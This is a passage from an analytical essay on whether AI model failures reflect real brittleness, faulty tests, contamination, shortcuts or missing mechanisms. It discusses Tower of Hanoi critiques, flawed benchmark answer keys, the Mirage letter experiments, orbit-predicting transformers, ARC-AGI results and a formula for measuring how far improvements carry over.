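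Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. Claude Opus did most of the writing, by the comment's own account, but readers can check its arguments for themselves. One concerns the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves takes roughly

T(n) = 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000, which fits within the limit of 64,000 that the Apple group set, but thirteen need about 82,000. Some models also stopped early and explained that they didn't want to make the answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually succeeded, though the comment admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

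The second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With N pairs of people and a boat that holds k, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible, and counted every answer to them as a failure. A third puzzle, about stacking blocks, asked for the shortest solution but accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions attempted a harder task than it needed to pass.

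Shojaee and colleagues then revised the paper. They removed towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs, but kept their main claim because models were already failing at eight disks. The whole answer at that size takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move usually came around move 40, too early for an output limit to explain it. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a similar example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a seven-disk puzzle that takes 127 moves. The model put a larger disk on a smaller one at move 23, then reported at move 63 that all the disks had arrived.

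Lawsen also raised the possibility that tiny errors add up, since a model that gets 99.99 percent of tokens right will write 10,000 of them without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. A rough calculation suggests that a constant error rate isn't the whole explanation. If the first mistake comes at move 40 on average, the model makes an error on about one move in 40. At that rate it would solve the 31 moves of a five-disk tower with probability

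(1 − 1/40)³¹ ≈ 0.46

or a little under half the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk towers almost every time, so its errors must have become more frequent as the tower grew.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To avoid the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the current position. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

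The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. The Apple group regards the version with the larger boat as a different puzzle and a poorer test of planning. The new results partly support this, since Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. But Gemini also solved the smallest puzzles easily, whereas the Apple group's models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. So not all reasoning models of the time failed on puzzles that small.

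The objections explain the failures on the impossible crossings and the tallest towers, but not the failure at eight disks. Even that failure is poor evidence of brittleness, because a taller tower needs many more moves, and few people could write out the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake. It is more interesting that models could state the method and still not follow it. Lawsen's short program is weak evidence of understanding, since textbooks have printed it for decades and a model could produce it from memory. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about the systems of late 2026 from the sizes at which they failed.

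### Wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, gives a model a bug report and the code of a real project. Hidden checks then test whether the model's repair works. To produce this version in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems screened by three engineers and kept 500.

Many faults got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the checks required a detail that the report didn't mention. For one problem, a repair could pass only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the bug without it. In another 18.8 percent, the checks covered work that nobody had asked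 for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its checks also required repairs to two others.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems it audited, but it had chosen the ones most likely to be faulty. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, were flawed. If no model could pass any of those honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, and faults in the test, rather than only the models' limits, may partly explain the slow progress.

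Mathematics tests have the same trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42 percent of the problems had errors, and 338 problems remain.

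Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted the models' absolute scores more than the comparison between them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Separating real progress from the effect of a better answer key requires scoring older models on the corrected problems too, which Epoch has done for some of them.

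Errors in the answer key can make a model look brittle when it isn't, if they are more common in the changed version of a test than in the original. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the problems in both versions, but the key is wrong for 2 percent of the original problems and 12 percent of the changed ones. If every error causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, the model will score about 88 percent on the original and 79 percent on the changed version, although it is equally good at both. This is a real risk for perturbation tests, because their changed problems are new and few people have checked them.

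### Contamination

The faults described so far make a model look worse than it is, but *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, usually makes it look better. A model trained on an unusual case and its answer can pass the test without being able to handle other unusual cases, so contamination can hide brittleness.

Leaked test problems can also exaggerate a drop in score. If only the original problems have leaked, a model may score 90 percent on them from memory and 60 percent on new versions, even though it would have scored 60 percent on both without remembering the answers.

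One way to detect contamination is to ask the model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the relevant file and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID.

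A model's output can also contain information that the test didn't provide. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. Success on a task that should be almost impossible is also suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such SWE-bench problems, and for one of them its reasoning correctly mentioned a detail that programmers added to the software around the time of the problem.

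Testers can also compare an old test with a new one of similar difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The older questions had more time to enter training data, so contamination is a plausible explanation.

All these methods can miss contamination. A model may have learned from a problem without being able to recite it, or it may have seen a reworded or translated copy. A model's failure to recite a test is therefore weak evidence that it never saw the test. OpenAI's search showed that each of the three models had seen at least some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

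The methods can also give false alarms. GPT-5.2 could have learned the detail it recalled from the software's public release notes, as a well-read programmer might. Comparing old and new contests works only if they are equally difficult for models, and human results indicate that only roughly. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data to check. The best protection is to write new problems after the model's training has ended and keep them private, although there is some risk of a leak each time they are run on a company's servers.

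### A checklist

Before treating a failure as evidence of brittleness, a tester should:

1. Make sure that every item has a solution, and have someone solve it without seeing the answer key.
2. Check that the instructions ask for exactly what the grading rewards.
3. Give people the same items and score them by the same rule.
4. Find the first mistake in the model's work and see whether it came before any limit on length or memory.
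5. Repeat the test with the memory and tools that the system has in ordinary use, keeping the items and the reasoning effort the same.
6. Try any special harness, without changes, on tasks its designers hadn't seen.
7. Look for signs of contamination in both the familiar and the changed items, and confirm the result on new ones.

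## Finding the cause of a failure

Once a tester has ruled out faults in the test, the failure must come from the model. How long the failure is likely to last depends on its cause.

Often the training data lacked examples like the case that went wrong. A developer can add some, and the failure should soon disappear, though gaps elsewhere may remain. A model may also have learned a *shortcut*, which is a pattern that gives the right answer in most training cases but isn't the reason the answer is right. In the car-wash question, the shortcut is that people usually walk short distances. More data of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, because the pattern still gives the right answer in most of the new examples. Or the system may have no mechanism that can do what the task requires. Examples alone would not fix that, and developers would have to change the design.

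Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 before he left the company. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that models don't have a very good way to update their internal knowledge after a failure. But a model can write down what went wrong and use the note later, so frozen weights alone don't explain why it failed at a particular task.

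Fixing a failure with new training examples doesn't prove that missing examples were the whole cause. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, describes a small sliding puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong after writing that it had double-checked its solution. Training on such puzzles would probably fix that, but the essay treats such failures as clues to more basic abilities that models lack. If the missing ability is checking one's own work, the same weakness will cause mistakes in other tasks.

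### Telling a shortcut from the real rule

In an invented example, a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the picture. The mark appears on 95 percent of the X-rays from patients with pneumonia and on 5 percent of the others. A model that predicts pneumonia from the mark alone will be right 95 percent of the time. At another hospital, which uses the portable machine for half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it, the same model will be right 50 percent of the time.

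A million more X-rays from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, because the mark would predict the disease just as well in them. To find it, a tester has to separate the mark from the disease, for example by erasing the mark from a sick patient's X-ray. If the diagnosis changes, the model was using the mark. The paired questions about errands worked the same way, with a small edit that changed what the errand required but left the tempting cue in place.

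The example also shows why a shortcut can persist for so long. Training rewards right answers on the training data, so if a shortcut produces those answers, training doesn't tend to replace it with the real rule.

### Models trained on invented rules

A gap in the training data is easiest to find when the testers created the data themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* takes this approach by training models from scratch on strings of letters. Each question gives a string and two operations. F1 shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. The model has to write the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

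Models scored 100 percent on pairs of operations that they had seen in training. The experimenters then tested pairs that they had left out.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% |

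In the first two rows, the model had been trained on both operations but not on the pair being tested, and it got the second step wrong. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 made the same mistake when it had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because shifting a letter thirteen places twice brings it back to where it started.

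Even the 0.01 percent score was luck, because F1 and F2 produce the same result for some strings, such as ANAN, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property. This is about 0.006 percent, enough to account for the score.

In the last two rows, the model carried out the operations in the order it had learned instead of the order in the question. It still got every answer right, because these two operations give the same result in either order. When the experimenters added a third operation for which the order does matter, the models got no steps and no answers right in the same kind of test. A tester who graded only the answers in the two-operation version would have concluded that the models could follow the instructions in any order.

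Changes in length caused equally sharp failures. A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 100 percent on those and zero on strings of two, three, five or six letters. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, it gave a four-letter answer. When the experimenters grouped the training texts so that their lengths varied, performance on other lengths improved.

Changes in format, such as inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question, lowered accuracy more gradually, and insertions did the most damage.

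When the experimenters trained a model further on data that included a missing pair, it quickly learned that pair from only about 0.015 percent of the data. The network could therefore carry out the operations and had mainly lacked examples. *Mirage* warns that a developer who repairs every failure this way only slightly widens the range of familiar cases, which is close to the piecemeal-repair reading.

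It also offers a theorem to explain the failures:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

R_test is the average error on the test distribution, R_train is the error on the training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one case. Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The last term allows for chance in a sample of n examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

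The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. If none of the test cases could occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B, so in this case the theorem does not predict how well the model will do. A model that had learned the real rule could still get every such case right. The evidence that these models did not learn it comes from the experiments.

### Whether small models speak for large ones

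*Mirage* repeated the tests with networks of 62,000 to 3 billion weights, which partly answers the objection that we can learn little about commercial systems from tiny networks. The larger networks learned the familiar cases faster but failed in the same way on unfamiliar ones. The experimenters also trained two existing language models on the letter tasks. The rows for one and three operations show results after training on questions with two operations.

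| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar pairs, 5 percent noise in the question | 32.3% | 9.96% |

These models had been trained on a vast amount of text, and the larger one still failed at almost everything new. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, at least up to 14 billion weights.

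A better objection is that the training data had very little variety. The markers for F1 and F2 mean nothing outside these tasks, and a model that always sees two operations gets no evidence that there could be one or three. The models with a swapped role for each token, described at the start, learned a general rule only when their training vocabulary was large. *Mirage* therefore shows how a large model behaves after training on narrow data, not how well it can combine skills learned from a wide range of text.

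Chess provides some evidence about larger models. Von Weizsäcker (2026) tested several generations of GPT on positions ranging from common ones that a model could have memorised to new ones it would have to work out. Performance fell steadily as the positions became less familiar, and was no better than random on those outside the training distribution. This makes it less likely that the pattern is confined to toy models. But the familiarity of each position was only estimated, and the study dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year.

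### The sliding puzzle

Bhatia's 15 puzzle model was also a small network. It solved almost every random board but failed on one that was a single move from solved. Its training data make the cause of that failure unusually clear.

The model was nearly perfect on boards that need at least 30 moves, as most random boards do, but its accuracy fell steeply on easier boards, which need fewer moves. Bhatia points out that human learners show the opposite pattern, since they master easy boards first.

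More data of the same kind would not help, because boards one move from the solution are too rare. If the solved board has its empty square in a corner, only two of about 10.5 trillion possible boards are one move away from it, so a random board would be one of them about once in five trillion tries. Bhatia would have needed about five million times as many random boards to expect even one such starting position. But a developer who knew these boards were missing from the data could add both by hand.

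Adding those two boards might teach the model nothing about boards that are five moves from the solution. Adding starting boards at every distance from the solution would be a better repair, and would also show whether missing examples were the whole cause. Since every training game began with a scrambled board, the model may have learned a shortcut of starting with moves that suit scrambled boards without checking whether the board was already in order. Training on easy starting boards should remove this shortcut, because the usual opening moves would no longer work.

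A missing mechanism is a poor explanation here, because the same network correctly finished thousands of games that passed through nearly solved boards.

Large language models are harder to diagnose on such puzzles, since a failure could come from misreading the board, forgetting the rules or planning badly. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a smaller, eight-tile version of the puzzle to separate some of these causes. Models that failed a puzzle got more attempts, with three kinds of feedback. This helped in some cases, particularly when GPT-5-Thinking got feedback that included suggestions, but the improvements were slow and took a lot of computation. In the last experiment, the models received a list of all valid moves and only had to choose the best one. A model that still fails with this list must have trouble choosing moves, even if it also has trouble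 working out which moves the rules allow.

### Whether an orbit predictor learned Newton's law

A network can predict its training data almost perfectly without having learned the law that produced them. Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to many other things:

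F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could infer this law from orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

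The experimenters then trained it further on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. They supplied 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's law would need few examples. The network's predictions were poor.

They also repeated this training on 10,000 solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five different samples, the program found five different formulas for the network's predictions, and none was Newton's. One of them was

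F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether, as did two of the others. The same program recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the masses and positions directly, so the search itself worked. It would be a mistake to think the network contained this odd formula, though. A search has to return something, and a strange result is mainly a sign that the predictions follow no simple law.

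An experiment with the board game Othello shows more clearly what a network can learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them the board, until they nearly always produced a legal next move. When the networks were then trained to reproduce the board, they often got squares wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same moves as the real one. The networks had apparently kept track of only enough of the board to produce legal moves, which was all their original training required.

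To measure this, the experimenters repeatedly gave boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1 and trained the networks on a few of them. A network that represents the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and should be able to give different positions different labels. The experimenters scored each ability, with 1 being perfect. A transformer that had learned Othello was no better than an untrained one at recognising the same position (0.70 against 0.71) and worse at telling positions apart (0.62 against 0.84). Networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

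### The Stanford reply

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that particular design choices caused the orbit failure, and they changed those choices one at a time. If they are right, the failure doesn't show that transformers lack a mechanism for finding physical laws.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label, as if it were a word. Before training, the labels of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which positions were close together. A straight-line formula for reading each coordinate from its label gave an R² of 0.86. Without an accurate map, a network can't work out the distances it needs to calculate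 gravity.

In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of labels V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of labels requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The formula comes from small experiments, and extra data helped less in larger ones.

Using the actual coordinates instead of labels removes this problem but creates another. Each prediction becomes an input for the next, so small errors build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

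With both changes, the network predicted orbits well but still did not calculate forces precisely. With 100 past positions as input, its internal activity matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the two most recent positions, it matched the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

A standard approximation for moving objects explains the difference:

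r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

A planet's next position depends on its last two positions and its acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The network that sees 100 also predicts long orbits more accurately, because an error in any one position matters less. The network without Newton's law was therefore better at the task it was trained for.

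The reply is good evidence that transformers can represent gravitational force, so the original failure doesn't reveal a limit of transformers in general. It is less clear how widely the fix works. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network but, unlike in the original test, did not train the network on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues had argued that a network may contain information without using it when it learns something new. Liu and colleagues expect a network with Newton's law to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. Their orbits were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of the same mass every time.

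The other doubt is that the experimenters already knew the answer. They limited the network to two positions because physicists know that Newton's law needs only two. Someone searching for an unknown law would not know how many positions to allow, and a language model that could see only two words would be useless. The repair kept the present method of training a network on examples, but people had to adapt it to the problem.

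### Replays of failed games

Researchers can at least read what a commercial model writes while it works. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of ARC-AGI-3 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 percent on the hidden games. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each public game and used AI tools to compare it with the models' reasoning. A person then checked the findings.

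The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, the player copies a pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, an arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball. This looks like a shortcut that relies on a resemblance on the screen instead of evidence about the rules.

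In other games, a model completed a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a click teleported the character, but the first level was easy enough that Opus still won it in 37 actions. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets until the run ended.

The two models also failed in different ways, though both scored close to zero. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory early and act on it instead of testing it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories but had trouble committing to one. In ar25, it correctly described a mirror effect, then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

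These diagnoses are less certain than those for the toy models. A model's written reasoning may not match how it reaches its answer. In the letter experiments, for example, models gave the right answer after writing the wrong steps. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs with a setup that encouraged it to explain its reasoning. The official harness may also have contributed to the failures, since it caused at least one later OpenAI model to lose its private reasoning between moves, which makes it harder to apply what worked in one level to the next.

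### What changed with Astra

A few months later, ARC Prize found much better notes in GPT-6 Astra's games. Astra turned what it saw into short symbolic rules and used them to plan several moves ahead. In the game wa30, a single line of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

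In the trial where Astra could run code, one of its programs for the maze game compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A check like this might have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, where its theory about clicking made wrong predictions on the second level.

Astra's results make it unlikely that earlier models lacked a mechanism for turning observations into rules and revising them, though this was a reasonable suspicion before. The exception would be if Astra's developers changed the method without disclosing it. The results don't show why Astra improved, and if it improved through practice on similar games, a lack of such examples could explain much of the earlier failure.

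The notes might also be a by-product of understanding rather than a cause of success. A tester could check this by changing one rule in the notes and seeing whether Astra's next moves follow the changed rule. If they did, Astra would be relying on the notes.

### Evidence and repairs

A failure can have several causes, and fixing one may reveal another. After Liu and colleagues fixed the orbit network's map of positions, the network still fitted ellipses until they shortened the history it used.

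| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | Evidence against it | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing example** | Accuracy follows how often similar cases occur in training, and a few added examples fix the failure | The model fails on cases that were common in training | Add cases chosen to fill the gap, with enough variety to cover its neighbours |
| **Shortcut** | Answers follow a cue when the tester changes the cue and leaves the real rule alone, or right answers come with wrong steps | Answers stay right when the cue points the wrong way | Train on cases where the cue and the rule disagree, or change the design so that the shortcut stops working |
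| **Missing mechanism** | The failure survives varied examples, clear rules and enough memory, but a specific change of design removes it with the same data | A system of the same design succeeds after ordinary training | Change the network or how it learns, or supply the mechanism from outside, for example with stored notes or code |

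## Checking whether an improvement carries over

A repair may fix only the failure that prompted it. To tell whether AI is at an early stage and maturing or is just being repaired one failure at a time, a tester has to wait until a gap closes and then measure the same ability in a form the developer could not have trained for.

Clock reading makes a convenient example, since the best model in the 2026 Stanford AI Index got only about half of its clocks right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains the next model on a million pictures of clocks and its score rises from 50 to 95 percent. Fresh pictures of clocks would only confirm that the training worked. Pressure gauges would reveal more, because reading one also means comparing a pointer with a scale, and a person who can read clocks learns to read gauges in about a minute. The tester gives the old and new models the same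 gauges and works out how much of the gain carried over:

C = (G_new − G_old) / (K_new − K_old)

Here K is a model's score on clocks and G is its score on gauges. If the gauge score rises from 40 to 76 percent, C is 36/45, or 0.8, as the early-stage reading predicts. If the score rises only from 40 to 43 percent, C is about 0.07, and the developer has mostly taught the model about clocks.

The developer may also have trained on the tests used to check whether an improvement carries over, so the tester needs new, private questions for them. The tester should also choose these tests before seeing any results, because searching through enough tests would eventually reveal one on which the model hardly improved. Ten points on one test may mean more than ten points on another. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model that halves its number of actions can quadruple its score.

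### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC tests come fairly close to this design, because a new version has appeared each time models began to master the old one. ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in November 2019, contains 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw the reflections of pale blue diamonds. The solver gets two attempts at each puzzle, and only an exactly correct grid counts.

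Early AI systems solved almost none of these puzzles. During a public competition in 2024, the record on the hidden puzzles rose from 33 percent to 55.5 percent. OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75 percent in December 2024, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5 percent about a year later.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format, but its puzzles combine more steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Some puzzles also contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer, or a rule that changes with the context. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent. In December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at 54 percent when run with software from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its solutions. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 percent in July 2026, 16 months after the test's release. AI systems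 had taken about six years to reach 90 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches. They emphasise that scores fell two- to threefold between the first two versions of the benchmark for every type of approach, and conclude that AI has a fundamental weakness in combining known parts. The table shows that the drop varies more than this summary suggests. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model are very small networks from 2025. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which took an hour and a half to train.

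| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% | 80–88% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% | 84% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | 84.6% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 7% |
| Average person | 77% | 60% | 22% |

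### Poor transfer or harder puzzles

People also did worse on ARC-AGI-2, so part of the drop in scores comes from harder puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues describe human accuracy as nearly perfect on every version, which is true only of panels of people, not of individuals. The two human averages in the table come from different groups, online workers for ARC-AGI-1 and more than 400 other test-takers for ARC-AGI-2, so the 22 percent drop for people is only a rough guide. The small networks' scores dropped far more, which harder puzzles alone can't easily explain.

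Opus 5 lost a smaller share of its score than people did. But its failure rate rose almost fourfold, from 2.5 to 9.6 percent, while people's less than doubled, from 23 to 40 percent. Whether Opus 5 held up better than people therefore depends on whether one counts successes or failures.

A bigger problem with treating Opus 5's 90.4 percent as evidence of transfer is that its developers could have trained on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, which had been available for 16 months. ARC Prize already believed in December 2025 that models were "overfitting" to both versions of the benchmark. The hidden puzzles resembled the public ones so closely that training on public ARC data could raise a model's score even if no hidden puzzles had leaked. ARC Prize could not tell whether companies were doing this on purpose.

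Models finished before a new version of ARC-AGI came out provide cleaner evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at that test's launch in March 2026. Poor transfer probably explains only part of this fall, since ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory, and its official harness handled memory badly for at least one model. Six months later, the best comparable score was above 60 percent.

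Each version has therefore lasted less time than the one before. Growing general ability or growing effort on the test could explain this. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores in their model documentation, which gave them a reason to work on the test.

### Witness

Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private set of interactive puzzle games, similar to ARC-AGI-3 but much less famous, so it is a good way to check whether Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 carried over. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and around 20 percent for Anthropic's larger Fable models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much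 smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

Results on individual games suggested the same thing. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this difference looked like the result of training on games of that genre. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so the company could have done such training.

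Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weaker result on one unusual game might be isolated. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. He said judging how broad the gain was would require detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. This rules out the most extreme version of piecemeal repair, in which no improvement carries over to other tasks. We can't tell how much carried over, because The Decoder gives neither the number of games in Witness nor Opus 4.8's total. Only Ning can inspect the games, so outsiders can't check whether some are unfair or harder than they look.

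Ning compared puzzle games with programming, where models first mastered HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then did well in frequently updated contests, and now work as coding agents. He expects similar progress in puzzle games as researchers add more unusual cases and developers train on them. On this view, piecemeal repairs eventually add up to a broad ability. Researchers could test this by measuring how much training it takes to close each new gap. If the amount keeps falling, earlier repairs are probably helping with later ones.

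### Practice on generated puzzles

How far a gain spreads may also depend on how developers achieved it. A common method is to write a program that produces practice puzzles. Two NVIDIA researchers, as team NVARC, won the 2025 competition with a model of only 4 billion weights (NVIDIA, 2025). *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that they had trained it on 3.26 million puzzle samples, many of them variations of the same puzzle.

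Nguyen and Trinh then tried to improve this model with more varied practice. Their program generated 12,000 rules and tried them on sample grids to remove those that behaved alike. It also rejected any puzzle that a simple shortcut could solve, such as returning the input unchanged or swapping one colour. This left 95,993 puzzles.

The extra variety did not help. The original model averaged 28.96 percent on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and 31.72 percent after further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles. A version trained on those real puzzles and all the generated ones scored 28.61 percent. Repeated runs of one system typically varied by about two points, so the generated puzzles may not have done any harm, but they clearly didn't bring a large gain, even though they added 12,000 new rules.

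Skill at real ARC puzzles didn't carry over well to the generated ones either. Another of Nguyen and Trinh's models, which eventually scored 44 percent on the hidden ARC puzzles, solved 5 of 45 test grids from one generated set and none of 28 from another. The generated puzzles also use coloured grids, so the format was familiar, but they may be harder. The 28 came from a collection whose typical grid has about twice as many cells as ARC's, and the model reached its limit on written reasoning every time. Human scores on the same puzzles would help show whether this was brittleness.

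### Answers that a computer can check

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. ARC suits this method because the program can grade an answer just by comparing two grids. The Decoder considers reinforcement learning a plausible cause of Opus 5's gain, which Anthropic hasn't explained.

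Nguyen and Trinh used a simpler version of the method on Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model. They had it solve public puzzles, selected 1,036 written solutions that ended in the right grid, and trained the model on those. The written reasoning was essential. An earlier version, trained on 37,201 examples with only the final grid, scored 2.08 percent on the hidden puzzles. After more training on the official puzzles, it couldn't solve any of nine test grids that were in its training data.

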